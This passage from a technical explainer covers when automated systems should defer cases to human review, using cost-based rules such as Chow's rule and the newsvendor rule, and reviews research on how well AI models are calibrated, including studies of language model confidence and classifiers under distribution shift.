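Denis and colleagues estimate the unknown variance by training a second model to predict the squared errors of the first. They also find the penalty for rejecting a case hard to interpret, since the same penalty can lead to almost any number of rejections. So they fix the share of cases that people can take and use unlabelled cases to find the variance limit that produces it. Cheng and colleagues instead train a predictor and a rejector together. In their training loss, a large squared error counts against accepting a case, and the penalty counts against rejecting it. The rejector can therefore learn which cases to reject without estimating their variance, though it learns this for the penalties used in training.

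Variance is a good guide to deferral if all the distributions have the same shape, because a wider one then always has a larger residual cost. If the shapes differ, distributions with the same variance can have different residual costs. The earlier operation that takes 100 minutes four times in five and 200 minutes otherwise has the same mean and variance as B, but its residual cost is 80 instead of 56. If a check costs 60, the hospital should buy it for this operation and not for B, but a variance limit would treat the two the same way.

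The hospital can sometimes decide whether to buy a check without knowing the shape of the distribution. With Scarf's buffer, the expected cost is at most σ × √(cu × co), which is 20 for A and 80 for B. A check costs 30, so it isn't worth buying for A, whatever the shape.

It also doesn't need many records. Suppose it has timed ten operations of each kind, and found standard deviations of 10 minutes for A and 40 for B. If the times are normally distributed, the standard 95% confidence interval for the residual cost is about 10 to 26 for A and about 39 to 102 for B. Both intervals are wide, but neither includes 30. In *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012) calculate such intervals for the cost of an order when demand follows a binomial, Poisson or exponential distribution.

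### Unequal costs do not always call for a review

A system should not always ask for help when one error is much worse than the other, as the next table shows. An idle minute counts as a loss of 1 throughout, and durations are normally distributed.

| Cost of a minute of overrun | Buffer for A | Residual cost for A | Buffer for B | Residual cost for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 31.9 |
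| 4 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| 19 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 65.8 | 82.5 |
| 99 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 93.1 | 106.6 |

A check is worthwhile only if the expected cost that remains after adding a buffer is more than the cost of the check. Checking A is not worth a cost of 30, even if a minute of overrun costs 99 times as much as an idle minute, because the hospital can avoid most of the expensive overruns by booking another 23 minutes. If the two errors cost the same, B gets no buffer but is still just worth checking, because the hospital can't reduce one kind of error without adding as much of the other.

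Screening is similar. If a miss costs 5,000 instead of 50, the maximum expected cost of the best automatic answer rises only from 4.5 to 5.0, because the system can always answer "present" and risk a false alarm at 5. Many more cases do go to review, since the lower threshold falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. But if a false alarm cost only 0.9, no case would be worth a review at 1, whatever the cost of a miss. Childhood malaria can come close to this. The disease can kill and treatment is fairly cheap, so where malaria is common and no test is available, fever alone is enough reason to treat a child.

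The argument depends on having a safe, low-cost action, which some decisions lack. For example, removing an organ that may be healthy is not a safe response to an uncertain scan. The argument can also fail when the shape of the distribution is in doubt. At a cost of 99, A's residual cost is 26.7 under a normal curve, but it could be as high as 99.5 by Scarf's formula. A hospital that knows too little about very long operations to trust the normal curve might therefore want a person to look at A after all.

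### Where do the cost figures come from?

The costs used so far are invented. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that costs are known and fixed, and list this as a limitation of their analysis. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that people who run real systems usually don't know the costs. The cost of a review is easier to estimate than the cost of an error because it is mostly someone's time. Errors are harder, especially if the harm is measured in a different unit, such as years of life.

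Instead of setting a cost for each check, an operator can set a target, either by limiting the error rate among the cases that the system decides alone or by fixing the share of cases that it must decide alone. Franc and colleagues prove that each of these targets leads to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to act below some level of expected cost and defer above it. A target therefore implies a cost per check. If the hospital has the scheduler check half its operations and picks the B half, it behaves as if a check cost between 14 and 56. The implied cost also changes with the mix of cases. If B operations rose to 80% of the total and the scheduler still checked half of all operations, three in eight B operations would go unchecked, even though each would still be worth checking if a check cost 30.

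Another way to compare the harms of two errors is to ask people at what probability they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. At exactly 20%, the expected harms of having and skipping the biopsy are equal, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (0.8 ÷ 0.2).

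Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built a method for comparing medical tests on this idea in 2006, called decision curve analysis. Its main quantity is the net benefit of a model at a threshold probability t:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Suppose 120 of 1,000 men have cancer, and a model gives 300 men a risk above 20%, including 100 of the 120. Its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, equivalent to finding 50 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy would score −0.10, and giving none would score 0. The analyst repeats the calculation at a range of thresholds and plots the results. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, the method fills a gap between measures such as calibration, which don't directly show clinical value, and full decision analyses, which are too unwieldy for everyday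 use.

*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies decision curve analysis to the choice of whether to defer a cell sample to an expert or a tissue test. At its lowest threshold, 0.05, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral. At its highest, 0.30, it counts 2.3 times as much. Over most of that range, the model had a higher net benefit than referring every sample or none. A decision curve can thus support using a model when the exact ratio is unsettled, but it doesn't determine which ratio is right.

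People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked groups of postgraduate health students, most of them doctors, when they would treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The students listed the harms of treating wrongly and of failing to treat, discussed them, and divided 100 points among them. The share of points given to wrongful treatment is the threshold, which was roughly 50% in all four groups. When students instead decided whether to treat individual patients based on descriptions, the threshold was 36%. A 50% threshold implies that the two errors are about equally bad, while a 36% threshold implies that a missed case is nearly twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

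Two groups used the same method to weigh a change of HIV treatment, but one arrived at 24% and the other at 46%, or cost ratios of about 3 and 1.2. These were small classes and the exercise was mainly for teaching, so the exact numbers mean little, but they do suggest that an elicited cost ratio can easily be wrong by a factor of two. There may also be no single right ratio. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, and that clinicians and patients weigh the same risks differently. Inferring costs from past behaviour is also difficult. When Olivares and colleagues did this with hospital bookings, their answer changed with what they assumed about the forecasts.

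The practical response is to try a range of costs and see which decisions change. In the screening example, suppose a miss costs somewhere between 25 and 100. The upper threshold stays at 0.80, and the lower one moves between 0.04 and 0.01. Cases between 0.04 and 0.80 need a review at every cost in the range, so only cases between 0.01 and 0.04 depend on the exact figure. If the condition is rare, there may be many of these, and the ratio is then worth estimating more carefully. Yu and colleagues call their ratio of 100 to 3 to 1 illustrative and vary the cost of a miss from 1 to 500.

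### Costs that fall on someone else

A wide range of costs does not help if it covers the wrong person's costs. The operator of a screening system pays for the reviews, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss causes 50 units of harm, of which only 5 reach the operator, through complaints and lost business. An operator who counts only those 5 will answer "absent" for every case with a probability below 0.20, instead of below 0.02. At a probability of 0.15, the expected harm of that answer is 7.5, which a review costing 1 would have prevented. This can happen even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the operator follows Chow's rule exactly.

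Legal liability can shift more of the harm back to the operator. It would also help to include the people at risk when setting the error costs. Jacobs and colleagues had no patients in their pilot, so they recommend involving them in further work on the method.

Some harms have no agreed cost, such as a wrongful imprisonment or a death that a person might have prevented, and people can soon mistake an operator's chosen figure for a measurement. For such decisions, a fixed requirement of human review has considerable advantages. An inspector can check whether a person reviewed every case much more easily than whether the operator chose the cost honestly. The requirement also avoids relying on tiny probabilities. If an error is a million times as costly as a review, Chow's rule lets the system act alone only when its risk of error is below one in a million. Confirming a rate that low with 95%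 confidence would take about three million cases without an error.

People may also want a human decision for reasons unrelated to the error rate, such as having someone who can hear their side and answer for the result. European data protection law partly reflects this by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

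The usual reply is that a fixed review requirement also implies a price for preventing an error. If each review costs 10 and one in 100,000 prevents a serious error, preventing one serious error costs a million. The same reviewers might prevent more harm by looking at doubtful cases elsewhere. They may also stop looking closely if almost every case they see is fine.

This reply is strong where review serves only to catch errors and the cases are numerous and routine. It is weaker where the probabilities are too small to verify or the operator has a reason to understate the harm, because the calculation then depends on the disputed numbers. It also leaves out the value of having a person who is accountable for the decision. A fixed requirement therefore seems best suited to decisions that are rare, severe and hard to reverse. For example, a hospital could require a surgeon to approve every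 amputation and still use residual cost to decide which room bookings the scheduler should check.

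## Where does a system's uncertainty about one input come from, and does it hold away from the training data?

The newsvendor rule and Chow's rule both start from probabilities for each case. So far we have assumed these are correct, but a real system has to estimate them. It can use how far one answer outscores the others, how large past errors were on similar cases, how much several models disagree, or how often one model repeats its own answer. None of these measures is itself the chance of being right, so each is useful only as far as it is related to that chance, and that relationship can change when the cases change.

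### Class probabilities and temperature

A system that sorts inputs into classes usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_k is the score for class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ T)

where the sum runs over all classes and T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose a system for satellite images gives a score of 4 to forest, 2 to pasture and 1 to water. The probabilities are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. They depend on how much better the image fits one class than the others, and not on whether it fits any of them well. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes in the list, even if the image shows a car park and the list has no class for car parks.

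Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for a classifier that is too confident. Raising T to 2 in the example changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and forest is still the most likely. To fit T, an engineer freezes the classifier, runs it on labelled cases that were not in its training data, and picks the T with the lowest average loss. The loss on a case is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. A probability of 0.5 for the right class gives a loss of 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident errors raise the average a lot. If a two-class system gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on every case and is right on 80% of them, the best T is about 3.3, which lowers the 0.99 to 0.80.

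A few hundred labelled cases are enough because only one number has to be fitted. The same number applies to every input. With two classes, it cannot change which cases the system is least sure about, so it can correct the system's calibration but not how well it ranks cases by uncertainty.

### Predicted spreads and ensembles

For a numerical outcome y, such as the length of an operation, a network can output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimises

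log σ + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)

The first term increases the loss as σ grows, and the second increases it when σ is small and the error is large. If an operation runs 20 minutes longer than forecast, the loss is 4.3 with σ at 10, 3.5 with σ at 20 and 3.8 with σ at 40. Over many similar operations, the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error, so σ measures the noise in the kinds of cases that the network has seen. The network also outputs a σ for an unfamiliar kind of operation, but it has not learned that σ from past errors on operations of that kind.

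An ensemble is meant to capture this missing part. An engineer trains several models that differ in their random starting values, and sometimes in their data, and averages their predictions. For numerical outcomes, the combined variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose every model predicts an operation's length with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, but half predict a mean of 90 minutes and half predict 150. The combined mean is 120 minutes and the combined standard deviation is √(40² + 30²), or 50. The increase from 40 to 50 comes from disagreement between the models, which tends to be larger where the training data are sparse. But models trained on the same records can all learn the same mistake, and the combined variance will not reflect it.

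### Signals from a language model

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The usual summary is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores 0.88. The score measures how predictable the wording was, which isn't quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

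Ghosh and colleagues compared two other simple signals: the confidence that a model states in words and the agreement among its repeated answers to one question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares all of these signals on nine open reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, for 36 combinations in total. The table also includes the paper's own method, BASC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

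| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC applied to token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among 100 repeated answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
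| Predictor trained on labelled answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Agreement among repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the other methods, but it requires 100 extra answers per question. The probabilities of the final answer alone do worst on all three measures, probably because a reasoning model has usually determined its answer before writing it. It therefore gives the last few tokens probabilities near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

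### BASC: learning agreement from pairs of answers

Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC) needs repeated sampling only during calibration, not in daily use, and it needs no labelled answers. The model answers each of a few hundred calibration questions twice, and the method records a 1 if the two answers agree and a 0 if they don't. One record is weak evidence about its question, but records from many questions with similar token probabilities can be combined. If the two answers agree on 120 of the 200 questions with a token probability near 0.8, then a new answer with that score has about a 60% chance of agreeing with a second attempt, and BASC gives it a confidence of 0.6.

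Isotonic regression does the grouping by finding the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. If six questions, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the records 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, it averages the second and third and gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. An optional earlier stage trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state, and replaces the token probability with this better score. In use, the system produces only one answer and uses the curve to convert its score into a confidence.

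Zollo and colleagues prove that the difference between BASC's confidence and the true rate of agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of calibration questions n grows, whatever the quality of the score. The guaranteed rate is slow, roughly n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many questions, and they note that the bound is loose at the sizes they used. A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. At any stated confidence, the error in predicting correctness can be as large as the error in predicting agreement plus the average gap between agreement and correctness, and more unlabelled questions reduce only the first of these. The second seems to be small in mathematics, since even raw agreement among 100 answers had an ECE of 0.037, but the ECE of raw agreement was 0.144 on general-knowledge questions.

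The guarantee also requires that new questions resemble the calibration questions. When Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, the ECE of BASC with a learned score rose from 0.046 to 0.095. With general-knowledge questions, it rose from 0.119 to 0.157. Uncorrected token probabilities still had higher ECEs, at 0.101 and 0.290, though the difference in mathematics was small. The simpler version, which recalibrates token probabilities directly, had an ECE of 0.140 in mathematics, worse than with no correction. The ECE of agreement among 100 fresh answers hardly changed, since that method uses no calibration questions.

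For deferral on familiar questions, the results favour BASC. Zollo and colleagues had the system abstain on between 5% and 90% of questions, starting with the least certain. The learned score raised accuracy on the remaining questions more than token probabilities or stated confidence did. Its average confidence also stayed close to the actual accuracy on both the kept and the rejected questions.

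### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence can also be trained. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The trainer can add a reward of 1 − (p − c)² for a stated confidence p, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is highest when p is the true chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 60%, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.76, while stating 0.9 gives 0.67.

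In practice, models often state too narrow a range of confidence values for the reward to work well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that their confidence clustered on a few high values even when they were wrong. Training can only reward values that the model produces, and Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model produces it. After such training, one model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples with confidence values spread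 evenly over the whole range, which improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once after reading the question and again after reasoning and answering. The first confidence can only be about the question, so its training target is the share of correct answers among several attempts at that question. The second can take the particular answer into account, so its target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the first target is 0.6 on every attempt, while the second is 1 on the six correct attempts and 0 on the other four.

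The first number is harder to train because its target is the same for every attempt at a question, so its reward varies little. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, this number collapsed to a handful of values. They now train it alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model.

Both models were trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares the final stated confidence before and after CALIBER on similar problems and on three unfamiliar tests. GPQA has difficult science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA have factual questions.

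| Model and test | Share right after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
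| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

This is a good result for trained confidence. Calibration improved on every test, including three that look nothing like the training problems, and accuracy was only 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points below that of the same models trained for right answers alone. But the smaller model's results on GPQA show that a low ECE doesn't mean a model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its ECE fell by more than three-quarters while its AUROC stayed a little above chance, because the model had become less confident about hard science in general rather than about its wrong answers in particular. Both models also remained far too confident on SimpleQA, where nearly all their answers were wrong.

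Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to check that matching them matters. On familiar mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the swapped targets (ECE 0.024). But the swap made both models do worse on all three unfamiliar tests, and the larger model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.111 to 0.256. Comparing the methods only on familiar problems could therefore have led to choosing the wrong one.

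Two choices in the evaluation make the results look somewhat better. Finlay and colleagues used the familiar mathematics test to choose which training checkpoint to report, and they left out responses that were malformed or stuck in a loop, which a deployed system would have to send to someone.

### Satellite images under cloud

The confidence of image classifiers, like that of language models, is difficult to carry over to new conditions. Lehmann and colleagues, whose simulated clouds were an earlier example of covariate shift, tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. On top of each encoder, they trained a small classifier for each of four sets of images. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per set, then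 added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

On clean images, the systems were right 84% of the time on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third grade of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Confidence fell much less, so ECE at the fifth grade ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. Motion blur did less damage, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 at the third grade.

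Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have helped. The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking at the third grade of cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The usual corrections did not help much either. At the third grade of cloud, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders trained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on photographs. This isn't surprising, since the temperature was fitted on clean images that needed little correction. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues had reported the same weakness in 2019.

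Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at the third grade but not reliably beyond it. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third grade and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The five classifiers in each ensemble used the same encoder, so they probably shared its mistakes. An ensemble of separately trained encoders might do better. A Gaussian-process classifier, which keeps a range of possible functions instead of a single one, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

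Lehmann and colleagues also had the systems abstain on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption grew, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few encoders abstaining slightly lowered accuracy. They conclude that a system cannot avoid its confident errors by deferring the cases it is least confident about.

However, the gain shrinks partly because removing a fixed share of answers can't raise accuracy as much when few of them are right. If 84% of answers are right, removing the worst 10% can raise accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. If only 15% are right, even a perfect choice of which to remove raises it by less than 2. A fairer measure averages the error rate among the kept images over every possible share kept, then subtracts the same average for a perfect ranking. This excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187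 at the third grade of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. At those levels of accuracy, a random ranking would score about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. By this rough calculation, the excess was about a quarter of a random ranking's on clean images, half at the third grade and 70% at the fifth.

The confidence scores still carried some information under heavy cloud, though much less than on clean images. They did not indicate that the whole batch had become unreliable. With only 15% of answers right, a person should probably look at every image, and removing the lowest-scoring tenth makes little difference.

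The encoders trained on satellite images were the more overconfident group. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this is because these encoders' outputs changed less when cloud or noise covered the image, so the classifier received nearly the same input as before and its confidence changed little. The evidence is a correlation across encoders, and one encoder whose outputs changed little was also the least overconfident of all. The study simulated the corruptions and never retrained the encoders for the task, so a system built for one task might behave differently.

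### Why a consistent error looks safe

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what such training teaches and identified another reason trained confidence can fail on unfamiliar inputs. They trained each of ten open language models to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the right option on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with that probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

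They then compared the learned confidence with a second quantity, the model's consistency, which is

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks among them at random. It does not depend on which option is right.

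Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with their accuracy. Its confidence was about right where the model did well, but far too high on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. Confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although actual accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.99.

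The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems fell between the training problems in difficulty, whereas a medical test topic such as ophthalmology was new. When Yax and colleagues gave the science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more closely the learned confidence matched consistency and the less closely it matched accuracy. During training, too, confidence tracked consistency first and accuracy only later.

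Yax and colleagues explain this by the information available to a model. For any question, the model has its own spread of probability over the options, but it can learn how often it is right about a topic only from marked answers on that topic. If the training text repeats a false belief often enough, the model can be as confident in it as in a true one, and nothing inside the model then distinguishes the two.

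A deferral rule based on confidence can therefore miss a consistent error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold for acting is 0.75, so a system with a confidence of 0.88 acts whether its answer is right or wrong. Asking again would not help much, since ten repeated answers would all be the same wrong option about 74% of the time (0.97 to the tenth power). BASC would assign high confidence because the model's answers agree with one another. Detecting the error requires information from outside the model, such as a recorded outcome, a person's answer or a second model that makes different mistakes.

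Consistency is still a useful signal despite these results. It was the part of the training that carried over to new subjects, and the better a model is at a subject, the more often its consistent answers are right. The risk is greatest in subjects where a model is weak but answers consistently. The experiment used fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason first might learn a better signal.

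### Measurements on frontier models

Many of the methods above need access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give for their strongest models. Researchers therefore mostly test the confidence levels written in these models' answers, and the results depend heavily on the task.

Some models give good confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, against 0.105 for a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. Larger models within a family were better calibrated. In a test on mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing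 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy differed from its stated confidence by only 0.008 at the highest confidence level, where a system would act alone.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, had 19 models judge whether portraits were real or generated. Stated confidence was inflated in the models tested in June 2026 but improved in July's leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Across all 19 models, however, confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as generated.

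An easy task can make a model look well calibrated. On a simple chart-reading test in Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100 and was right 97.1% of the time. A harder test asked six models questions about a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 78.9% when it also held many others. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

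The largest gap between estimated and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 that were well posed and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). Choosing problems by their high estimates selects for overestimates, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on problems someone else picked.

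Its estimates were better for ranking the conjectures (AUROC 0.714) than as probabilities. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures with estimates of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes, but they suggest that a mathematician could use the estimates to decide which conjectures to try first. Khaitan and colleagues also distinguish ranking from probability, and advise against reading the estimates as chances of success.

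A model's stated confidence can also fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on the unusual task of guessing an author's age from a piece of writing. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

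Calibration has improved as models have become more capable, but unevenly. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions. When it first appeared, models got fewer than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. On its public leaderboard in late 2026, the top model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39. The second and third both get about 46% right, but their errors are 20 and 51, so models with about the same accuracy can differ greatly in how far their confidence can be trusted. The questions exaggerate the problem, because contributors could submit only those that several leading models had already failed.

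In October 2026, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reported that all eight models in its test on questions with images were overconfident on average, by amounts ranging from 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 59.6 points for the worst model. It recommends using stated confidence only to sort answers into groups, and having people check a sample from each group to estimate its real accuracy.

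*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests how well the newer GPT-6 models judge whether a text contains made-up claims. GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 16 percentage points and GPT-6 Luna by 18. On one type of error, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. Among the judge models in that test, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%. A good calibration score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a different task, and a hospital will have to check on its own operations whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

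## What does a wrong uncertainty estimate do to the margin and the threshold?

The newsvendor rule and Chow's rule give the best decision only if the probabilities are right. If they are wrong, the hospital books the wrong amount of time or checks the wrong operations. Some errors in the probabilities are nearly harmless, but others leave the hospital worse off than if it had no system.

### Overconfidence moves the threshold

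Suppose a system overstates its chance of being right by the same amount, μ, on every case, and let R be the cost of an error divided by the cost of a review. Under Chow's rule, the system should act when its chance of being right, p, is at least τ = 1 − 1/R. But the system compares p + μ with τ, so it acts whenever p is at least τ − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction.

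The riskiest case that the system now decides alone has an error risk of 1/R + μ. Its expected cost is

R × (1/R + μ) = 1 + Rμ reviews

A person could have settled the case with one review, so the excess is Rμ. The table shows the effect of overstating confidence by two percentage points (μ = 0.02) and how small μ must be to keep the excess below a tenth of a review in every case.

| Cost of an error, in reviews | Correct threshold | Effective threshold | Cost of the riskiest accepted case | Largest tolerable μ |
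|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 3.0 | 0.001 |

The more unequal the costs, the more accurate the probabilities must be and the harder they are to check. Measuring the error rate near the threshold to within the tolerance in the last column, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 labelled cases when an error costs 2 reviews and about 38,000 when it costs 100. All of these cases must have a stated confidence close to the threshold.

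Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence, because a needless deferral wastes at most one review, but it can still make the system useless. If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, the system should defer any case where its confidence is below 0.99. If it understates its confidence by more than 0.01, even a case it is certain to get right falls below that threshold, so every case goes to review.

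Suppose an error costs the hospital as much as 100 reviews, and the system's true chances of being right are spread evenly between 95% and 100%. If its confidence is accurate, the average cost is 0.9 reviews per case. If its confidence is 2 percentage points too low, people review every case, and the average cost is 1.0. If its confidence is 2 points too high, the average cost is 1.3, so the hospital would do better to switch the system off and have people review every case.

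A low expected calibration error (ECE) gives little reassurance when the costs are this unequal. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, measure calibration by how much someone loses by trusting the forecasts instead of reinterpreting them in the best possible way. This loss is at most twice the ECE if the payoffs of a decision range from 0 to 1, and at most 2 × R × ECE if the costs range from 0 to R reviews. With an ECE of 0.03, the loss is at most 0.12 reviews per case if an error costs 2 reviews. If an error costs 100, the limit is 6 reviews per case, which is no use because reviewing everything costs only 1 per case.

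The actual loss may be far below that limit, because miscalibration causes a loss only when it changes a decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) derive the exact loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. Among all cases with the same stated confidence, let c be the share that the system gets right. If c and the stated confidence lie on opposite sides of the threshold τ, the loss is R × |c − τ| reviews per case. Otherwise it is zero. For example, if the threshold is 0.90 and c is 0.85, a stated confidence of 0.70 causes no loss, but a stated confidence of 0.91 causes a loss of half a review per case.

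Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this formula on six language models and 14 sets of posts that might contain hate speech, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Its estimates accounted for 88% of the variation in how much recalibration improved the decisions. ECE and three similar measures predicted this improvement very poorly. An operator should therefore check calibration near the threshold in use, even if the model has a good overall score.

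### Small errors in the buffer are cheap

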